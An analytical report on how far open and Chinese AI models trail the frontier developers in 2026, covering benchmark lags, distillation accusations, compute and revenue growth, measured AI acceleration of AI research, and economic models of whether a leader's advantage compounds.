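| Model | Release (2026) | ECI | Outscored | Fell short of | Months behind at release |
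|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23 | 159.4 | All earlier models | – | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19 | 156.6 | All earlier models | – | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 16 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 8 | 155.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2–4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 20 | 151.6 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5–8 |
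| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (Alibaba) | April 20 | 150.2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5–8 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 7 | 149.9 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 8–9 |

These lags are less exact than they look. The Alibaba and Z.ai models scored 0.2 points apart, yet the table lists one as at least five months behind and the other as at least eight. The uncertainty range for each score is more than nine points wide. A laboratory's lag also grows after each release until its next model comes out. If a model comes out five months behind and its successor follows four months later, the lag grows from five months to nine in between, an average of seven.

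*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) splits the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each era. The first row below counts from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
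| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to match a leading model halves with each era. That trend depends on three eras and on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks, and with GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the time falls by 30% in the last step. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release, so a different starting model would have given a much shorter time for that era.

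Epoch found a slightly longer lag in 2026, while SemiAnalysis found a much shorter catch-up time. Both can be right because OpenAI and Anthropic now release models more often, so followers can match each model sooner and still be as far behind as before. The two companies released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

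### Two months or eight for the same model

The measured lag also depends on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's result on one benchmark to rule out a faulty setup.

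| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly secret | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Secret | 78% | 60% | 44% |

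DeepSeek's model nearly matched the leading models on public tests but fell far behind on private ones. Part of the reason is that companies publish the results that make them look good. Developers probably also train their models on tasks that closely resemble known benchmarks. Epoch also finds that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. The public tests are easier as well, and when every model scores above 90%, the scores can't differ much.

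On CAISI's combined scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were therefore about three times DeepSeek's, and GPT-5.5's were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the same dispute in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular text ranking while costing 40% less. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published, scaling01 counted 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8 but only 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks tested agents or vision, and none tested hacking. K3 did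 worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch's tests of advanced mathematics.

By scaling01's calculation, K3 lagged by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score. On ECI, which covers a wider range of skills, the calculated lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

Kimi K3 clearly trailed the best American models in government tests of hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2, the best open model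 of the month before.

The earlier GLM-5.2 had come closer to the frontier of its time. In July, CAISI (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. But AISI does not expect this lag to predict whether open models will match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. K3's results suggest that open models had not matched it by July.

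Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than as a length of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at 3%. A percentage gap shrinks as scores near a ceiling, and it cannot be converted into months.

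#### Models that nobody outside can use

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, selected partners had the model from April 7, and the public got the related Fable 5 only in June. Such delays can greatly affect estimates of how far followers lag. Kimi K2.6 narrowly passed Opus 4.6 on one index about two and a half months after Opus 4.6's release, but *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, put the true gap at about six months when Mythos was included.

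Including a hidden model such as Mythos Preview lengthens catch-up time because it raises the level that followers have to reach. It does not change K3's calendar lag, because K3 was well below Mythos Preview. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models as a group would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of 9 to 14 months. These are forecasts, as is the lag of up to nine months that Ahmed reported in November.

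Leaders also hold finished models back for testing. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. They point out that such delays are not new and so cannot explain why followers now catch up faster. But if followers release their models within weeks of finishing training, lags measured between release dates are too short by the difference in waiting time.

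### How methods spread

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for having a tenth as much compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax together. Copying offsets such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

Publication is the most open way for followers to learn new methods. A follower reads a paper or takes apart a downloadable model, rebuilds the method, tests it at small scale and then starts a training run. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, although its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for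 the training run, and the leader keeps making progress during that time. Leaders also read followers' papers, and DeepSeek has published several techniques that anyone can use.

Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings made a method work. This could be worth a lot to a developer that can afford only a few large experiments. But staff move in both directions, and the richer companies pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

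Even if a rival learns only that an approach works, it can put all its compute into that approach instead of spreading it over many ideas. Epoch compares the effect of knowing that something is possible to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although DeepMind had disclosed little about it. Followers still have to find out how to make an approach work. Z.ai and MiniMax use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so what they learn from the leaders has not eliminated their need for extensive experiments.

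### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model directly. The follower opens accounts with the leader's service, or buys access through resellers, and sends many requests that exercise the skills it wants, such as writing code with tools. It saves the answers, and the reasoning behind them if it can get it, then discards the poor answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. The follower can also use the leader's model to grade answers from its own model, which scaling01 thinks can already count as distillation.

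Distillation does not take much data. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

How much compute distillation saves is harder to say, because the evidence comes from different kinds of comparison:

- Training Qwen models on R1's answers gave them scores on one mathematics benchmark that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On a science benchmark, the saving was only several-fold.
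- Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, probably not enough to cover a tenfold gap. The guess also fits the lags of four to seven months that Epoch measured. A tenfold lead in training compute equaled about eight months of progress at the 2025 pace, so a follower with a tenth of the compute and no other disadvantage would be eight months behind. If distillation cut its compute needs by a factor of three, it would be about four months behind. With a tenfold gap, the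 measured lags would correspond to a reduction by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This is only a consistency check, since nobody knows the true compute gap for most of these models, and Chinese developers differ from American ones in more than compute.

Epoch notes several limits to distillation. Small models cannot learn everything a larger model can do. On a science test, DeepSeek's R1 scored 72%, while models distilled from it with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62% and 34%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks. Long reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a follower still has to build its own training tasks. A leader can also keep its best model to itself or a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. And because distillation requires a better model to copy, it can bring a follower close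 to the leader but not past it.

#### The accusations of 2026

American accusations grew through the year. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared.

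On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, reports that a single campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. Some operators had reportedly rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

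The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Developers routinely distill their own large models, as OpenAI does with its mini models. The dispute is about false accounts and training on a competitor's model without permission. Both sides have an interest in how the public sees it, and Anthropic's counts of exchanges come from its own records. Those counts also do not show how much the resulting models improved, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure what distillation contributes to China's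 AI industry.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a partial comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch guesses that ByteDance used compute inefficiently in developing its Doubao Pro model. This is consistent with distillation saving compute, but a guess about one company is weak evidence.

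### Whether more compute made better models

The table compares Epoch's estimates of compute in use at the end of 2025 with the scores of models released afterwards, to check whether the developers with the most compute lead. The ECI column gives the highest score from the table of laboratories above. The November column comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which uses a different index.

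| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | ECI, spring 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 159.4 | Second |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 156.6 | Third |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 156.2 | First, with 65 points |
| Meta | 1.00 | 155.1 | 44 points |

In the spring, the four developers ranked in the same order on both measures. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two orders would match by chance about 4% of the time. But the match could easily change, because Google and Anthropic were less than half a point apart on ECI, far inside the margin of error. The spring column also leaves out Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at about 161, above OpenAI's best. If that model is included, Anthropic was already ahead in April with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute.

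By November, Anthropic led among released models too, although the compute figures were by then 11 months old and Anthropic had rented a lot of capacity since. Three weeks earlier, on October 28, a Google model open only to selected users had taken first place on the same index.

Google and Meta own the most chips of any frontier developers, but neither has led for long. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. Within a year the company had recovered enough that Muse Spark was only two to four months behind the leading models at its release. In November, however, its Muse Wonder model was again far below the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index.

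Colossus 1, the largest site of its time, did not give SpaceXAI a lasting lead either. Epoch estimates that the company used far more compute to train Grok 4 than OpenAI used for GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (SpaceXAI) | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
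| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was three months older, and GPT-5 passed Grok 4 a month later. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Five months after Grok 4's release, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of it with less than a hundredth of the compute. But DeepSeek's model was 7 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out two weeks earlier. The compute figures leave out experiments and the compute used to build any stronger model whose answers the follower trained on, so they make followers look more efficient than they were.

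With so few developers, researchers cannot separate the effect of compute from that of the other advantages that tend to come with it. The companies with the most chips also pay the highest salaries and buy the most data. A good model also brings in money for more chips, so some of the link between compute and quality comes from quality leading to more compute.

Still, the cases are consistent with compute being necessary at the frontier but not determining which company leads there. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute in use as Anthropic. If a tenfold lead in training compute is worth eight months of progress, a 1.46-fold lead is worth about 40 days, less than the average of 51 days between the two companies' releases. Which of them is ahead in a given month can easily depend on which released a model last. A tenfold gap is too large for release timing to offset, and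 no Chinese developer, with or without distillation, has yet led Epoch's index.

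## How revenue and AI-run research can make a lead grow

A lead of a few months can still last if the leader uses those months to build its next lead. It could do this through two loops. In the revenue loop, a company uses compute to serve customers and spends the revenue on more compute. In the research loop, it uses compute to run AI agents, whose research produces better models, including better agents. The lead grows if either loop runs faster at the leader than at its rivals.

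### Revenue that buys compute

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is the best evidence for the revenue loop. According to Epoch AI, the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Its revenue for the second quarter alone was over $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of the company's November 2 securities filing.

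Spending on compute has risen along with revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Borrowing lets an AI company expand its computing capacity before its revenue can pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a computing program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, investors lend to a separate company, which buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from the chips,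 promises to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% on most of the debt with that promise and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it, though the investors without the promise are also repaid last. Google gives similar support to the rent on five data centers, even though it competes with Anthropic.

A fast loop does not by itself make a lead grow. Suppose a developer earns r dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on compute, and then spends a share s of that revenue on compute the following year:

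next year's compute spending = this year's compute spending × r × s

Outside money can let a developer spend more on compute than it earns in revenue, which pushes s above 1. Two developers with the same s and the same revenue per dollar of compute, r, grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. The leader's relative lead grows only if it earns more per dollar of compute or raises more money per dollar of revenue.

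OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.5 times as much compute in use as Anthropic, but Anthropic's spending has grown faster since. The loop has favored Anthropic, whose product sold better, even though it started with less compute.

#### How much of the world's compute is left to absorb

Neither company can outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI estimated in May that the two together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. By its calculation, if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

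The table gives an update based on Epoch's later figures, starting from its median estimates for December 2025 and a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, OpenAI's threefold and the world's 2.6-fold, which is the world's rate for the past year in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It also assumes that compute grows as fast as spending.

| End of | Anthropic's share | OpenAI's share | Together |
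|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| 2026 | 11% | 13% | 24% |
| 2028 | 27% | 17% | 44% |
| 2030 | 64% | 22% | 86% |

Almost all of the increase comes from Anthropic, and it depends on five more years of fourfold growth. A developer growing at OpenAI's rate grows only slightly faster than the world.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

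### What slows the revenue loop

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was on an eightfold annual pace in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came about because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, made up a growing share of the total. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up that rate once it accounted for most of the revenue. Growth of 47% a quarter amounts to 4.7-fold a year, which is extraordinary for a company of this size but less than half its earlier rate.

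Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute (r) also fell from $2.08 to $1.72 between the second and third quarters, as its compute bill rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. The cause was probably its expensive short-term rentals. When chips are scarce, some of the extra revenue goes to higher prices for the same chips.

Anthropic could struggle to afford its spending commitments if its revenue growth slows. The November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. If these fell due evenly over five years, Anthropic would owe $179 billion a year. To pay that with 58% of its revenue, it would need about $309 billion a year, 4.5 times its third-quarter pace. Reaching that level would take about a year at 47% growth a quarter, but four years at 10%. The even schedule is an assumption, and Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts.

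Contracts that reserve chips strengthen a developer's lead while growth lasts, because rivals cannot buy those chips. A developer that commits to less expands more slowly during a boom but faces less risk if demand falls.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic now measure the research loop, and in both cases the figures need some care.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the available compute had also grown a great deal. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

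OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference.

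The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it can rise because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks suit agents, and it can fall when researchers try more ambitious tasks. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether sessions succeeded and left out the uncertain ones. Researchers also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A doubled success rate does not mean doubled progress, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than the gains in these measures.

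METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, looked at overall progress instead. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens.

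Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| How METR estimated the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
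| 95% range from uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

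Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. The redactions are a small piece of evidence about leads, because they suggest that Anthropic expected the details to help rivals enough to justify losing some credibility by hiding them.

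Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in the public version of its August risk report, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

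### What a twofold compute lead is worth in research

How much these gains help a leader in compute depends on how strongly research output rises with compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a formula that several analysts now use:

research output = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

In the formula, labor is how many times faster researchers work than they did without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, applied the formula to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, they would work √8, or 2.83, times as fast. Output would rise to 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times its earlier level. To double output, researchers would need to work about 3.5 times as fast.

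An eightfold increase in code may yield much less than eight times the value. Kwa notes that AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, and that people now have it write things they would never have bothered with. If AI code were 1.83 times as verbose as human code, his estimate of researchers' speedup would fall to about twofold.

A developer with twice its rival's compute and equally productive staff would produce about 1.37 times as much research (2^0.45). This result depends heavily on the exponent, as the table shows.

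| Compute exponent | Research output with twice the compute | Extra progress per year, in months at the rival's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 2 |
| 0.45 | 1.37 times | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 7 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 |

The exponent on labor is poorly known because developers add researchers, agents and chips at the same time, so outsiders cannot separate their effects. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. If that were right and progress had only doubled, the exponent would be about 0.28, half of Greenblatt's value. More likely, employees overestimate their own speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, including what employees had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

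The dispute over METR's 80% is partly about the same exponent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, money can buy more of the acceleration, and the revenue loop does more to speed up the research loop.

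Automation should also raise the exponent on compute, because compute supplies the labor as well as the experiments when agents do the research. A compute lead should therefore become more valuable as agents take over more of the work. If agents did all of it, and twice as many agents got twice as much done, the exponents on labor and experiments would add up to 1, and a twofold compute lead would double research output. Real agents would duplicate some of each other's work, so the sum would be lower.

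In August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used the most tokens each used more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices. That is at least $1.75 million over 250 working days, about ten times a junior researcher's salary at DeepSeek. List prices overstate what the tokens cost OpenAI, but a developer with a tenth of the compute can't give its researchers agents on that scale.

#### When a faster pace compounds

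A leader with a constant speed advantage gains the same number of months every year. The lead compounds only if better models speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Economists' growth models make this precise. Suppose that doubling the quality of a developer's methods makes further progress 2^d times as hard, while the better models it yields raise research output 2^f times. The growth rate of its methods is then proportional to

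compute^0.45 × methods^(f − d)

If both developers' compute grows at the same rate, a developer with R times as much compute as its rival gains an advantage in methods. When f is smaller than d, that advantage eventually levels off at R^(0.45 / (d − f)). When f is equal to or greater than d, it grows without limit. With d = 1, a twofold compute lead eventually makes the leader's methods 1.37 times as good as its rival's if AI does not help with research (f = 0), 1.87 times as good if f is 0.5, and 4.8 times as good if f is 0.8.

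AI can speed up research a great deal without making the lead compound. METR's finding that progress doubled would fit either a one-time gain from better tools or a feedback loop that keeps growing, because the two can look the same after a year.

### The argument for a decisive economic lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a modeling report, asks when an early lead would grow instead of spreading. It adapts an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an AI project so far ahead that it could stop everyone else from catching up. The economic version is a state in which feedback makes the leader's advantage larger over time and leaves the follower less and less able to restore the balance. The model has two blocs that compete in AI capabilities, in the use of AI across the economy, and in compute infrastructure. It contains three routes to such a lead:

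- Better AI speeds up AI research, which is the research loop.
- Wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the models.
- Income from AI pays for more compute, which is the revenue loop at the scale of a country.

In a simulation of 4,000 combinations of assumptions, a lead was counted as decisive when the leader's income was 100 times the follower's and still pulling away. Between 40% and 60% of runs produced a decisive lead, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. The AI-run research loop contributed to 96% of these leads. Only 82 runs reached a decisive lead through accumulation alone, nearly all by reinvesting income in compute. The median time to a decisive lead was about ten years with the research loop and about fourteen and a half without it, though some runs with the loop took only three.

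The percentages measure the share of the author's assumptions that lead to a decisive lead, not how likely one is. The model leaves out third countries, alliances and wider institutional responses, and the author presents the results as descriptions of how such systems behave rather than as forecasts. The more useful finding is that reinvested income is rarely enough on its own to produce a decisive lead, which suggests that large revenues would mostly maintain a lead unless AI also speeds up research.

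The report uses two historical cases to warn against expecting any lead to last. Britain's commanding lead in machinery and the United States' in semiconductors both eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns, Britain's despite active attempts to prevent it. Many people saw the same pattern in AI when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The report answers that a follower who builds an equally good model does not automatically have the infrastructure to deploy it widely. That is a fair point about income, but the semiconductor case is still relevant to AI-run research. Engineers used computers to design the next generation of chips, so the industry had a mild research loop, and the American lead still shrank. A modern research loop would have to be much stronger to keep a lead from shrinking.

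### Why leads may still spread

When AI agents speed up only part of model development, the remaining work limits the pace. Brinsa points out that even when agents prepare a test in a few hours, researchers may have to wait much longer for the training run it depends on. Suppose a new model takes four months of research and engineering and a two-month training run. If agents did the research and engineering instantly, the developer would still need two months per model, so it could develop models at most three times as fast. More chips can shorten the run, but only until the interconnect or the training method prevents the developer from dividing the work further.

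New ideas also get harder to find, and further gains get harder to measure because, as METR notes, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Diffusion works against both loops. Followers copy released models within months, and leading developers sell the agents that speed up their own research, so rivals' engineers can use them too, even if the terms of service forbid it. A leader therefore has sole use of its best agents only while it keeps them to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If agents keep improving quickly, this head start becomes more valuable each year, and leaders have more reason to delay releases. But delaying a release to speed up the research loop reduces revenue, which slows the revenue loop.

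### Telling a compounding lead from a renewed one

A leader renews its lead by replacing each lost advantage with a new one of the same size, which keeps rivals about as many months behind as before. With a compounding lead, rivals fall further behind each year. Several measurements would help distinguish the two.

| Measurement | If the lead compounds | If the lead is only renewed | Latest value |
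|---|---|---|---|
| Months that followers trail, measured the same way each time | Grows year after year | Stays about the same | Open models: 3 months in 2023–2025, 4 months in early 2026 |
| Leader's revenue per dollar of compute | Rises as its compute grows | Stays flat or falls | Anthropic: $2.08, then $1.72 |
| Research speed-up at the leader and at its rivals | The leader's keeps rising faster | All rise together | Anthropic: about 2 times in October 2026 |
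| Agents' success at the steps that hold research up | Climbs quickly | Stalls while easier tasks improve | OpenAI: 25% for inference code in October 2026 |

The first row is the most direct test, but it can mislead. Chinese developers could fall further behind because they lose access to rented chips, even if no research loop at the leader is speeding up. A better comparison would follow developers that can buy the same chips, such as Meta and SpaceXAI. If they kept growing their compute as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic but still fell further behind with each generation of models, the research loop would be the most likely explanation. The comparison should also include unreleased models that developers use internally, since a leader whose advantage was compounding would have the most reason not to release its models.

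## How short-lived leads change the incentive to invest and race

A company whose lead fades quickly must keep spending to renew it. Whether that spending makes sense depends on how much profit the lead brings in before it fades and how much it costs to renew.

### What a fading lead is worth

Suppose a lead brings in extra profit at a rate of p dollars a year, and this profit fades at a steady rate d. At an interest rate i, the lead is worth

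value = p / (i + d)

The rate d equals 0.693 divided by the half-life, which is the number of years it takes the extra profit to halve. The table uses an interest rate of 10%.

| Half-life of the extra profit | d per year | Value of the lead | Extra profit lost if the company leaves the lead unused for two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.08 | 5.5 months of initial profit | 29% |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 15 months | 11% |
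| 3 years | 0.23 | 3 years | 4% |

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, while the rent of an A100 has halved about every three and a half years. These figures don't measure profit directly, but they suggest that a lead in model quality belongs near the top of the table and the earning power of chips near the bottom. If two leads start with the same profit, a company should pay 6.6 times as much for one with a three-year half-life as for one with a four-month half-life.

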